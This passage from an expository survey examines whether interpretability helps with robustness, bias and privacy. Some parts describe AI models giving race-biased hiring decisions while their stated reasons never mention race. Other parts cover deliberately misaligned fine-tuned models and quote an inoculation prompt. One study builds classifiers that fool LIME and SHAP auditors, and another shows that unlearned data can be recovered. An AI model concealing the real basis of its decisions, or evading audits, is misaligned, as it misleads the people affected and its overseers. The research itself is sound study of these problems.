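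If the same model writes and judges the descriptions, it may repeat its own mistakes. For example, it might misread some text as sarcastic, describe a neuron as detecting sarcasm, and then misread similar text when judging that description. Using a different model as the judge helps somewhat, but models trained on similar text may share misconceptions. It is safer to have the model predict what an ablation or a new input will do, then run the network and compare the result with the prediction.

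AI agents also make it easy to try many analyses and report the most attractive one. The seven choices in *Explanation Multiplicity* would allow 128 analyses even if each had only two options. Yavuz wrote down the decision rules before each step and listed every change made after seeing data. The same practice would suit AI agents and be easier to enforce, because software can log everything they run.

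### Proofs of performance

A stricter standard is to prove that a network performs as its explanation implies. For the |x − y| network and whole numbers from 0 to 99, one way is to run the network on all 10,000 pairs and check every output, which requires no understanding of how it works. Another proof uses the mechanism. If x is at least y, neuron B outputs 0 and A outputs x − y. Otherwise, A outputs 0 and B outputs y − x. These two cases cover every pair, including untested pairs with numbers above 99.

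Researchers call the second kind a compact proof. Its length gives a rough measure of understanding, because someone who knows more about the mechanism has fewer cases to check. Such a proof also depends on how the network works. This one doesn't apply to the network that computes 2 · max(0, x − y) − (x − y), because that network has no neuron B, even though its outputs are exactly the same.

An explanation that is good enough for most purposes may still give a useless guarantee, because a proof has to account for everything the explanation leaves out. Suppose the explanation covers the main mechanism but ignores 10,000 weights, each of which shifts the output up or down by 0.001. If the directions are random, the shifts will typically add up to about 0.1. But a proof can't assume that they are random, so it has to either allow for an error of 10 or examine the weights in detail, which makes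 it long again.

Some researchers aim for guarantees about the circuit instead of the network's performance. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues provable guarantees for automatic circuit discovery, and *Certified Circuits* proposes guarantees that a circuit will stay stable when the examples change. Stability is useful, but it doesn't make an explanation correct. For example, the neurons that Yavuz selected for capital-city questions were very stable from one question to the next but showed no sign of containing information about a particular capital.

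## Whether explanations make networks more robust

A network is robust if it keeps behaving correctly when its inputs change in ways that shouldn't matter. Some changes are deliberate. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make the network get it wrong, although a person would still see the same truck or cat. Other changes are ordinary, such as a new camera, a different language, or questions on topics the training data didn't cover.

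Understanding a network could help make it more robust in two ways. People might notice that it relies on a spurious cue, a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but not in general, before the cue disappears and the network fails. Or they might find the mechanism behind a failure and change it. Both approaches should be compared with methods that don't require looking inside the network, such as collecting more varied data or adversarial training, which adds altered inputs, labeled with their correct answers, to the training data.

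### Horses with a watermark

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand questions. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), he had learned to read the faces of the people asking, and couldn't answer when he couldn't see them. Researchers now use his name for networks that get correct answers by relying on the wrong cues.

*Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) recounts the best-known case in image recognition. Lapuschkin and colleagues found a watermark in the lower left corner of about a fifth of the horse photographs in PASCAL VOC, a standard image collection. A classifier had learned to recognise the watermark and failed when they removed it.

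Ordinary testing tends to miss a classifier's reliance on a watermark, because the test photographs carry the same watermark. Suppose a fifth of the horse photographs in a test are watermarked, and a classifier recognises all of those and 70 percent of the others. It then recognises 76 percent of the horses overall, and that figure doesn't reveal its reliance on the watermark. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that an explanation can expose such a cue from a single test image. It also mentions a classifier that associated dumbbells with the arms lifting them.

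A heat map can't show whether a cue is spurious, though. In the 2020 paper, researchers trained an anomaly detector whose heat maps they expected to highlight horses. The maps highlighted watermarks, bars, grids and fences. Watermarks are clearly a spurious cue. Fences are harder to judge because horses often stand behind them, and a person has to decide whether that will hold wherever the model is used.

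*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) presents a way to measure how strongly such artefacts affect each class, and several methods for making a model rely on them less. Its researchers analysed ImageNet, a collection of faces and a collection of skin lesions, and describe the methods as effective. But a model that relies less on one cue isn't necessarily more accurate without it, because it may have switched to another cue, for example from watermarks to fences. Checking this requires comparing accuracy before and after applying these methods, on images that never had the original cue.

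Once someone suspects that a network relies on a watermark, they can check without a heat map by erasing the mark and running the model again, or by using the kind of direct query that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend for watermarks on X-rays. The explanation helps mainly by raising the suspicion. Training on more varied photographs could reduce the network's reliance on the watermark even if nobody knew about it, but only if the new photographs come from sources that don't share the mark.

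Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a similar cue in text. In a dataset for telling ChatGPT's writing from people's, one autoencoder latent separated the two fairly well but was active mainly on punctuation. The AI text more often ended in a full stop and the human text in a space. The researchers then reached the same conclusion with a plain linear probe, which also responded most strongly to punctuation when they ran it on 2.8 million tokens of other text.

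### Keeping bad advice from spreading

Changing a mechanism in a network is more ambitious than finding a cue the network relies on. Much recent work concerns emergent misalignment, in which a language model fine-tuned on something narrow, such as bad financial advice, starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Engineers want to control how the model generalises from the training examples.

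Concept-ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes chosen directions from a model's activations during training. If v is a direction of length 1, removing it turns an activation h into h − (h·v)v. For example, with h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). The model then has to fit the training examples using what is left. Any restriction might slow learning, and a model that has learned less bad advice will also spread less of it, so a convincing test needs a control that removes random directions instead.

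Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, use a softer version of the idea, penalising changes to certain features instead of removing them. To choose these features, they compared an 8-billion-parameter Llama model before and after fine-tuning that misaligned it, and looked for the autoencoder latents that had changed most. They kept only those that made the original model misbehave when pushed in one direction and made the misaligned model behave better when pushed in the other.

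They then fine-tuned the original model again with an extra penalty. For a latent that rises with misalignment, the penalty is

max(0, z − z₀)²

where z is its activation in the model being trained and z₀ is its activation in the untouched original on the same text. If the latent goes from 0.2 to 0.5, the penalty is 0.09. If it falls to 0.1, there is no penalty, so training remains free to change the model in other ways.

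The researchers used financial advice to find the latents and tested them on six kinds of training data. On average, misaligned answers to unrelated prompts fell by 93 percent. Incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points, and the model became about 4 percent worse at its assigned task, which was to give bad advice in one field. The researchers selected the latents with one set of prompts and measured misalignment with another, which guards against picking latents that work only on the prompts used to find them.

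Misalignment came back under prolonged training, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu present evidence consistent with the model rerouting it through other features or layers. Blocking a few known latents has the same weakness as ablating a few attention heads in GPT-2 small, where other heads compensated for the loss.

Some competing methods don't require looking inside the network. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during fine-tuning and leaves it out afterwards, so that the model associates the bad behaviour with the instruction. Another method penalises the model when its outputs differ from the original model's. Ustaomeroglu and Qu report a better balance of safety and usefulness than either method achieves. But *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) found that mixing in selected safety examples worked consistently,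 even when the examples added only 5 percent to the data, and the model still learned its narrow task. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) got better results than inoculation prompting by mixing in the model's reports about itself, although the largest mixture added 50 percent more examples.

These studies use different training data and tests, so we can't rank the methods by comparing their figures. Still, adding 5 percent more data is a hard alternative for BLOCK-EM to beat, since BLOCK-EM requires an autoencoder, a deliberately misaligned copy of the model and a search through more than 60,000 latents.

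### A living room in French

In Google DeepMind's comparison, plain probes on raw activations recognised unfamiliar kinds of harmful request better than probes on autoencoder latents did. Kantamneni and colleagues made a similar comparison on eight datasets whose test examples differed from the training examples. They changed the language in three datasets and altered names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters in another three. The other two were existing, more extreme versions of grammar and logic tests. Plain probes generally did better in this comparison too.

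One task was to detect the phrase "living room". The researchers measured success by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best latent scored 0.99 in English but 0.64 after they translated the prompts into French. It responded more to the English phrase than to its translation into any of 15 other languages, and not at all to the French one. Anyone who trusted a natural label for this latent, such as "mentions of living rooms", would expect it to work in French.

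Readable labels allowed a partial repair. The researchers had an AI model rank the latents by relevance and dropped those that seemed spurious, which raised AUC by 0.024 on the living-room task and 0.052 on the logic task. These gains were much smaller than the losses from the change in data. The obvious alternative would be to train a plain probe on several languages, which requires no labels for latents.

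Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes trained on autoencoder latents did no better on average than plain methods when the training data were scarce, unbalanced or partly mislabelled. They also show that a weak comparison can create an apparent advantage. Autoencoder probes that used a whole text beat plain methods that used only its last token on 19.6 percent of datasets, but on only 8.7 percent when the plain methods could also use the whole text.

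### How superposition could help an attacker

The most direct proposed link between interpretability and adversarial examples is superposition, in which features share neurons. An attacker can exploit this sharing by making many small interferences between features add up.

Suppose a feature overlaps with 400 others by 0.1 each. On an ordinary input, perhaps three of the 400 are present at full strength, and they raise the feature's reading by 0.3, which a negative constant can suppress. An attacker could instead raise all 400 by 0.025. The reading then rises by 400 × 0.025 × 0.1 = 1, as if the feature were there. The size of the whole change, measured as the square root of the summed squares, is 0.5, half of what it would take to add the feature itself.

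Elhage and colleagues found that vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled in their small networks as superposition formed, but they hesitated to say how much superposition explains adversarial examples in practice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest superposition may be the main cause. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and varied how often the features were present. Networks with more superposition were more vulnerable, except for a dip in vulnerability when features were arranged in exactly opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition.

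Gorton and Lewis had no way to change superposition directly in ResNet18, a real image classifier, so they could test only whether adversarial training reduces it. They measured superposition indirectly, by how accurately autoencoders reconstructed the network's activations. The reconstructions were more accurate for adversarially trained versions, which they take as a sign of less superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* objects that nobody has ruled out other reasons for the better reconstruction.

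Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, got a different answer. They counted a layer's "effective features" as

F = e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

and pᵢ is the share of the total activation that belongs to autoencoder latent i. Four latents with equal shares count as 4. If one has 70 percent and the others 10 percent each, they count as about 2.6.

If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should lower F. It lowered F when the task was hard or the network small, by up to 60 percent in tasks with ten classes. In tasks with two classes, F rose, at most doubling. In ResNet-18, F fell by up to half in early layers and rose up to fourfold in deep ones. These increases contradict the simple version of the hypothesis, but Bereska and colleagues acknowledge that F depends on how well the autoencoder recovers the network's features, so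 it may not track superposition closely.

### Testing the idea without autoencoders

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by studying the last step of a classifier, where each class has a known direction. In small synthetic networks, they used the overlaps between these directions to calculate which slight change to the input should do the most damage. An automatic search found almost the same changes, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means identical. When they gave the network as many dimensions as classes, it stored the classes at right angles, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

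This is strong evidence that superposition can be enough to make a network vulnerable. However, the synthetic inputs contained only clean evidence for each class, so once the interference was gone, an attacker could change the network's answer only by changing the correct answer too. Photographs contain much else that an attacker could alter without changing the correct answer.

The researchers therefore also trained vision transformers with a narrow layer before the last step. They measured how well the overlaps between class directions predicted an attack's side effects on classes other than the true one and the target. These are the correlations for two image collections:

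| Dimensions per class | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| 1.0 | 0.16 | 0.34 |

Attacks follow the overlaps closely when the layer is narrow, as the hypothesis predicts. But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that the CIFAR-10 transformers' resistance to attack stayed low and roughly flat across the layer widths tested, so widening the layer changed the form of the attacks without stopping them. Superposition in earlier layers could explain this, or the cause could be unrelated to superposition. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

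### What rival explanations predict

Ilyas and colleagues proposed an influential rival explanation in 2019, that the vulnerability comes from the data. Images contain patterns that help predict the right answer but can be erased or reversed by a slight change, and networks learn these "non-robust features" because they are useful. On this account, a wider network trained on the same images should stay vulnerable. If superposition is responsible, the same pattern could be fragile in one network and safe in another, depending on what overlaps with it.

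Both accounts can explain why an attack designed for one network often fools another. The networks may have learned the same fragile patterns, or they may have arranged their features similarly. In Stevinson and colleagues' synthetic networks, only 5 percent of attacks transferred when the inputs were uncorrelated and the networks arranged their features differently, compared with 98 percent when correlations in the data forced nearly identical arrangements.

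*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) tries to combine the two accounts. It uses the same kind of small network as Gorton and Lewis, but makes 30 of the 100 features strong and 70 weak, with the weak ones representing non-robust features. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features at every level of sparsity tested, while under ordinary training the network kept all 100 at the two highest levels. So adversarial training may reduce superposition by leaving fewer features to store.

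The experiment's setup makes this result less surprising. A weak feature could never exceed 0.2, while an attack could change an input by roughly 1 in total, enough to overwhelm any weak feature, so the network lost almost nothing by ignoring weak features. In real images, however, a fragile pattern might be among the network's most useful, and Elimadi acknowledges that his setting is far simpler than real classification.

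None of these experiments has produced a better defence than adversarial training, which Gorton and Lewis describe as still dominant. Adversarial training made their ResNet18 models more robust without anyone knowing which features overlapped. Adding dimensions worked in the synthetic networks, but it also gave them more capacity. A fairer test would reduce the overlap in a network of fixed size, then compare that network with an adversarially trained one under the same attacks and computing budget.

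## Whether explanations reduce bias

A network is biased if it treats people differently because of a protected trait such as race or gender, even if it relies only on something correlated with that trait. Explanations could reveal that the trait affects a decision, help engineers remove the effect, or give the person affected grounds to contest the decision.

People can often detect bias without an explanation, for example by submitting the same job application under two names and comparing the answers. This is harder when the network infers a trait such as gender from other details. *Bias in Bios* (2019) removed explicit gender indicators from a large collection of professional biographies. On a balanced sample, two classifiers could still predict a person's gender with 65.5 and 68.2 percent accuracy. *TaCo* (2023) calculates that guessing gender from occupation alone is right at least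 62 percent of the time in this collection, so a program that always names the right occupation reveals at least that much about gender.

### A postcode that survives erasure

Concept erasure tries to remove information about a trait from a network's activations. If v is a direction of length 1 along which two groups differ, the edit is

h′ = h − (h·v − b)v

It gives everyone the same reading, b, along that direction. With b = 0, it is the removal used in concept-ablation fine-tuning.

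Suppose a lender's network represents each applicant by two numbers, g for group (1 for A, −1 for B) and p for postcode (1 for north, −1 for south). Each group has 100 applicants.

| Applicants | (g, p) | After erasing g | p − 0.6g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 from A, north | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 0.4 |
| 20 from A, south | (1, −1) | (0, −1) | −1.6 |
| 20 from B, north | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | 1.6 |
| 80 from B, south | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) | −0.4 |

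Erasing g does not change the postcode. If the network refuses everyone in the north, it still refuses 80 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B.

A more careful edit erases the direction that separates the two groups' averages, which are (1, 0.6) and (−1, −0.6). The remaining value is proportional to p − 0.6g, which averages zero in both groups. A linear probe trained to tell the groups apart can then do no better than giving everyone the same estimate. But northerners still have positive values and southerners negative ones, so refusing everyone above zero has the same effect as before. A nonlinear network could also recover the group perfectly, because each of the four possible values occurs in only one group.

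*LEACE* (2023) gives a formula that makes average activations equal across groups while changing the activations as little as possible. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) warns that training a linear probe on the data used to fit such an edit is not a valid check, because the edit guarantees that the probe will fail on that data.

### Hiring for a named company

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested erasure on language models that screen job applicants. They used 111 real CVs from IT workers and changed only the name and pronouns to suggest a Black or White man or woman. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. The gap between two groups is the difference in the share of candidates the model would interview.

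In simple prompts, the instructions kept the gaps to about 2 percentage points or less. The researchers then added the name of a real company, job locations and text from its public careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. Racial gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gaps, but they returned when the researchers also told the models to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates.

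The gaps consistently favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Deleting the language about diversity from Meta's page made little difference, although that language had seemed a likely cause.

To edit the open models, Karvonen and Marks averaged their activations for each group on a separate set of artificial scenarios. The direction v was the difference between these averages, scaled by how much each activation normally varies. They set b halfway between the groups, since the Gemma-3 models could not give valid answers when b was zero, and applied the edit at every layer and token. The gaps fell to under 1 point in most cases and below 2.5 in all. The prompts still contained the anti-bias instructions, so the experiment compares instructions alone with instructions plus editing.

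The edit also reduced bias when the CV gave no name but mentioned a historically Black college, such as Howard or Morehouse. A college can also suggest prestige or region, but erasing a direction learned from explicit signs of race would be unlikely to remove a preference based on those. This suggests the edit could also reduce bias based on postcodes if the model infers race from the postcode and represents it along the erased direction. It would not remove a penalty that the model applies to the postcode directly, without inferring race.

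The table shows how much general ability each model lost, measured by the multiple-choice test MMLU, and how many more or fewer candidates it accepted in the realistic setting. All figures are percentages.

| Model | MMLU before and after | Candidates accepted before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9, 79.8 | 39.7, 32.9 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7, 75.2 | 79.6, 79.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3, 76.2 | 83.1, 86.7 |
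| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2, 69.5 | 53.5, 67.0 |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to reduced bias. Reduced bias doesn't seem to explain all of the change in Gemma-3 12B, where average acceptance rose by 13.5 points. The largest gap between groups that they report, for any combination of model, company details and instruction, is 15 points. Closing that gap by raising the disfavoured group to the favoured group's level would raise the average by only 7.5 points. The edit probably made this model more lenient towards everyone.

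Editing was clearly more reliable than instructions in these tests, but an employer that uses a commercial model usually can't edit its activations. The tests covered only two races and two genders, and the prompts had no detailed job descriptions. The researchers found the bias by swapping names, without looking inside any model. They also searched sparse autoencoder features for signs that could predict which models would become biased, but the results were too inconsistent to support a conclusion.

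### Professors, nurses and 55 deleted features

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tried to remove a bias from a classifier by inspecting its features. Their method, SHIFT, is for cases where the training data don't distinguish the right cue from the wrong one. They trained a classifier on the activations of a small language model, Pythia-70M, using biographies of male professors and female nurses from the *Bias in Bios* collection. Gender predicts profession perfectly in these data, so a classifier can fit the labels equally well using either.

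The researchers found the 67 autoencoder features that mattered most to the classifier's accuracy and looked at the text that activates each one. They judged 55 irrelevant to the profession, such as features that promote words associated with women, and set them to zero. Then they tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column below shows the percentage of its answers that matched the person's gender, where 50 is ideal.

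| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

This result is impressive because the researchers fixed the classifier without gender labels. They tried to do the same with neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them.

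An Alignment Forum post, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, later showed that a much simpler method does as well. Deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and training a new classifier gave 93.7 percent accuracy, with 89.2 percent for the worst group. This classifier used an earlier layer of Pythia than the original, and at the original layer the accuracy was 86.5 percent. The post also showed that ten of the 55 features, all immediately after the embedding, accounted for most of the effect. Removing only those ten gave 85.6 percent accuracy, with 72.3 percent for the worst group.

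The post criticises the test rather than SHIFT, because a method that could only recognise individual words would pass it. With SHIFT, unlike with deleting words, people can also discover a cue they hadn't suspected by reading the features, though nobody needed that help to suspect gender here.

Later researchers automated the method. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) replaced the human judge with a language model. *SAEBench* (2025) turned SHIFT into a standard score for autoencoders, the share of the lost accuracy that an edit restores:

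S = (accuracy after the edit − original accuracy) / (accuracy with ideal training − original accuracy)

For the original experiment, this gives (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86. However, *SAEBench* chooses the features to delete using a probe trained on gender labels, so it doesn't test whether people could find an unknown bias. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* reports accuracy similar to SHIFT's on three language models, with fewer features and much less computing time.

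### A racist classifier with an innocent explanation

Developers may also want to hide a bias. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built classifiers that discriminate but look harmless when explained by two popular input attribution methods. One classifier labelled defendants in the COMPAS data high-risk if and only if they were African American.

LIME and SHAP rely on altered copies of a record, which often look unnatural, so the researchers trained a detector to recognise them. If the detector classifies a record as real, the classifier bases its decision on race; otherwise, it uses an irrelevant feature that the researchers added. An auditor who uses LIME or SHAP therefore mostly sees how the classifier handles altered records, not real ones.

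LIME ranked the irrelevant feature first for every defendant in the test set, even though the classifier decided every real case by race. The version designed to fool SHAP kept race out of first place in 84 percent of cases and made the same decision as the racist rule on 91 percent of real records.

Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, repeated the COMPAS experiment and found combinations of LIME and SHAP that detect hidden bias substantially better. This makes sense, because the classifiers Slack and colleagues designed to fool LIME did not fool SHAP. But a developer who knew about the combination could try to train a classifier to fool it. Changing only the race in real records, as in the hiring tests, should expose a classifier that hides its bias when records look artificial, but not one that discriminates by postcode.

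A reasonable explanation can also conceal bias without anyone intending it to. Karvonen and Marks gave Claude 4 Sonnet the same CV under the names Tamika Williams and Todd Baker. Both explanations listed about 20 years of experience, a background in government or military work, and an outdated format. The model recommended interviewing Williams on the grounds that the experience outweighed the concerns, but rejected Baker on the grounds that it didn't. The researchers examined 63 CVs for which changing the name and pronouns reversed the model's decision, and found no mention of race or gender in its reasoning.

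A recruiter who saw only one of these answers would have little reason to object, and might trust the model more than if it had answered only yes or no. Neither study measured trust. A direct test would show some recruiters the decisions alone and others the decisions with reasons, then compare how often each group notices or overrules biased decisions.

### When two kinds of equality conflict

Even a perfect explanation can't settle what counts as fair. Suppose 80 percent of applicants in group A and 50 percent in group B would repay a loan. In both groups, a lender's scores average 0.9 for people who would repay and 0.3 for people who wouldn't. The overall average is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78 for group A and 0.60 for group B.

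People who would behave the same way get the same treatment on average, but the groups as a whole do not. The difference between the groups is always

(difference in repayment rates) × (difference in scores between repayers and non-repayers)

It can be zero only if the groups repay at the same rate or the scores don't distinguish repayers from non-repayers on average. So if the groups repay at different rates, the lender can't have both kinds of equality and a useful score.

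He and colleagues prove a corresponding result for concept erasure. If a trait is associated with the correct answer, any edit that equalises the groups' average activations both overall and among people with the same correct answer also destroys the linear signal for that answer. They found this conflict in chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the trait was whether the patient had a chest tube. After LEACE, the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. Erasing the trait separately within each diagnosis restored most of the accuracy lost with LEACE.

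An explanation can help people see which kind of equality a system violates, but someone still has to decide which kind matters more for loans, bail or hiring.

### A refused phone contract

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor credit risk. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and the information it sent her indicated very good credit.

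The dispute led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). The judges held that the customer has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The main purpose of this right is to let people express their view and contest the decision, so the explanation must be concise and intelligible, and let her understand which of her personal data the company used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The judges suggested that telling her the extent to which different data would have changed the result could be sufficient.

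By this standard, a network's weights or a circuit with hundreds of parts would be too complex, however faithful. A short list of rules, like those Rudin recommends, would easily meet the standard. Attribution scores are concise but can mislead someone who wants to know what to change. In the |x − y| network, for example, y has a Shapley value of zero even though changing y can change the output.

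The most direct way to answer the customer is to rerun the assessment with some of her data changed, which requires no knowledge of the network's neurons. The company might find, for example, that she would have passed with a different address. But many changes could reverse a refusal, and a company that chooses which one to report can leave out the most embarrassing. An explanation of what the company "actually applied" must be faithful, and the customer can't check that from the explanation alone.

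Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrets protected its method. The judges ruled that a company must give the allegedly protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests case by case. National law can't automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved. Authorities and courts could therefore examine more than the customer sees.

An explanation of one refusal can't show whether a company refuses one group more often than another, so checking for bias may require data on other people's results. In one case, an expert appointed by an Austrian court wanted a company to disclose a list of scores from the six months before and after a customer's own, so that the customer could check whether the company's explanation was accurate. A similar list could also help detect discrimination if it included each person's group. It would contain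 other people's personal data, however, so an authority or court would have to decide how much of it the customer could see.

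## Whether explanations protect privacy

An Austrian customer might need other people's scores to check the explanation she was given, but seeing them could compromise those people's privacy. Neural networks create a similar conflict because they can store personal data from their training. Understanding a network may help engineers find and remove those data, but an explanation may also reveal them to someone who shouldn't have them.

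### Separating recitation from general ability

The usual test of whether a language model has memorised a passage is whether it can reproduce the passage from its opening words. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) prompted OLMo-2 models with 64 tokens from a training document and checked whether the most probable continuation matched the next 48 tokens exactly. This test also counts text that a model could continue correctly without training on it, such as consecutive numbers. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) instead measures how much the loss on a record changes when researchers remove that record from the training data. Like other leave-one-out measures, this one can miss memorised text that appears more than once in the training data.

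Merullo and colleagues at Goodfire looked for memorisation in the curvature of the loss, which is how sharply the loss bends as the weights move in some direction. A memorised passage depends on very specific weights, so its loss curves sharply in a few directions, which differ from passage to passage. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 for one passage and 0 for 999 others, while a direction used for general grammar has a curvature of 1 for all 1,000. Averaged over the whole dataset, the memorisation direction has a curvature of 0.1 and the grammar direction has a curvature of 1, so memorisation lies in the flatter direction.

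To find these directions, the researchers recorded the activations entering each weight matrix and the gradients at its output, over about 20 million tokens. From these they calculated reading directions and writing directions. Each pair of one reading and one writing direction forms a rank-one piece of the matrix, as in parameter decomposition, and has an estimated average curvature. They kept the pieces with the highest curvature, enough to account for 60 percent of the total, and set the rest to zero. In the 7-billion-parameter model, they edited two MLP matrices in each of three layers.

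| Edit | Training passages recited | Historical quotations recited | Perplexity on other text (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| Curvature | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| Smallest singular values removed | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |

BalancedSubnet uses examples of memorised text to learn which individual weights to remove, and it did much worse on quotations it hadn't trained on. The curvature edit needed such examples only to choose which layers to edit. However, a simpler edit that ignores curvature (last row) did about as well. Curvature had a clearer advantage in a 1-billion-parameter model, which recited 27.7 percent of the quotations after the curvature edit and 39.6 percent after the simpler one.

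The edit also damaged some abilities. The larger model kept 95 to 106 percent of its original performance on logical reasoning and 93 to 99 percent on questions that came with a source text. On questions without a source text it kept 74 to 86 percent, and in mathematics only 66 to 74 percent. In one problem, it reasoned exactly as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Accuracy fell most on rare facts, dropping by 78 percent on the names of companies' chief executives.

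Losing rare facts might help privacy, since most people's addresses are rare facts too. But the edit can't remove one person's data on request and leave everyone else's in place. Merullo and colleagues don't claim the edit fully removes memories, and they expect some to return after further training. Slightly shifting the prompts doubled the average length of exact recitation, from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens.

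### Filtering messages at Rakuten

Personal data can also reach a model through its users' messages. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a filter for messages to the AI agents of Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. Goodfire, which supplied the technology, wrote the account with Rakuten.

A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, processes each message, and a sparse autoencoder turns the model's activations into features. A classifier uses these features to label each token as part of a name, address, phone number or email address, or as none of them. The engineers trained the classifier on artificial messages, to avoid using customers' data, and tested it on real ones. Its F1 score, which combines the share of personal data found with the share of flagged items that are correct, was 96 percent. The same language model scored 51 percent when asked to find the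 data itself. Larger models came close to the classifier's performance but cost 10 to 500 times as much to run.

The comparison with 51 percent overstates the features' advantage, because the classifier was trained for the task and the prompted model wasn't. A smaller model fine-tuned for the task did as well as the classifier on exact matches, and better when partial matches counted. The features carried over to real messages better than plain probes on raw activations did, though Google DeepMind and Kantamneni and colleagues found the opposite on other tasks. But the filter works whether or not anyone understands the features, and it doesn't search the model's weights for personal data.

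### Checking that a model has forgotten

European law gives people a right to have their data erased, so a company may need to show that its model no longer retains a person's data. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, distinguish exact unlearning, which retrains the network without the data, from approximate unlearning, which adjusts the finished weights. Retraining a large model for each request is infeasible, but approximate methods have no formal guarantee.

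A model's answers are a poor guide to whether unlearning worked. The probabilities it gives to words depend only on the differences between the words' scores, so scores of 2 and 1 give the same probabilities as 5 and 4. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model can therefore keep information in its activations without affecting its answers, if the information lies along a direction that raises all the scores equally.

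They then looked for such information in real models. For each layer, they trained a replacement for the model's last step on some of the supposedly forgotten questions and tested it on others. When asked for a year mentioned in a news story, one model answered 2004 after unlearning, but the replacement recovered the correct answer, 2005, from layer 28. An unlearning method called RMU had looked robust when researchers tested it with linear probes, but this stronger probe recovered much of the content.

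An inspection may find nothing because its probe was too weak. Goel and colleagues' audit has the same limitation. They train one probe on the original model and one on the edited model, require the two to agree, and measure how much both can predict about which texts the model was supposed to forget. This gives only a lower bound on what remains, so a high score is a warning of incomplete deletion, but a score near zero can't prove that the data are gone, although Goel and colleagues suggest that it might.

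Inspecting a model can also wrongly suggest that it retains texts it was meant to forget. A probe may distinguish those texts from others only because their subjects differ, so researchers should also try it on a model that was never trained on them. In a model that writes out its reasoning, unlearning lowered the accuracy of answers from 100 to 60 percent, while the reasoning still scored 0.83 for leaked content. *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries* (2026), which reports this result, concludes that the gap alone doesn't prove that the weights still hold the content.

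*Unlearning at Scale* (2025) instead proposes replaying training with the deleted records' contribution set to zero and everything else unchanged, including random seeds and learning rates. In a test on a 2.8-billion-parameter model with a random 5 percent of records deleted, the replay reproduced every parameter exactly. An auditor with the data and enough computing power could repeat the calculation without understanding any of the weights. But the developer must have recorded the original training for this purpose, so the method can't help with most existing models.

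### Explanations that give away the training data

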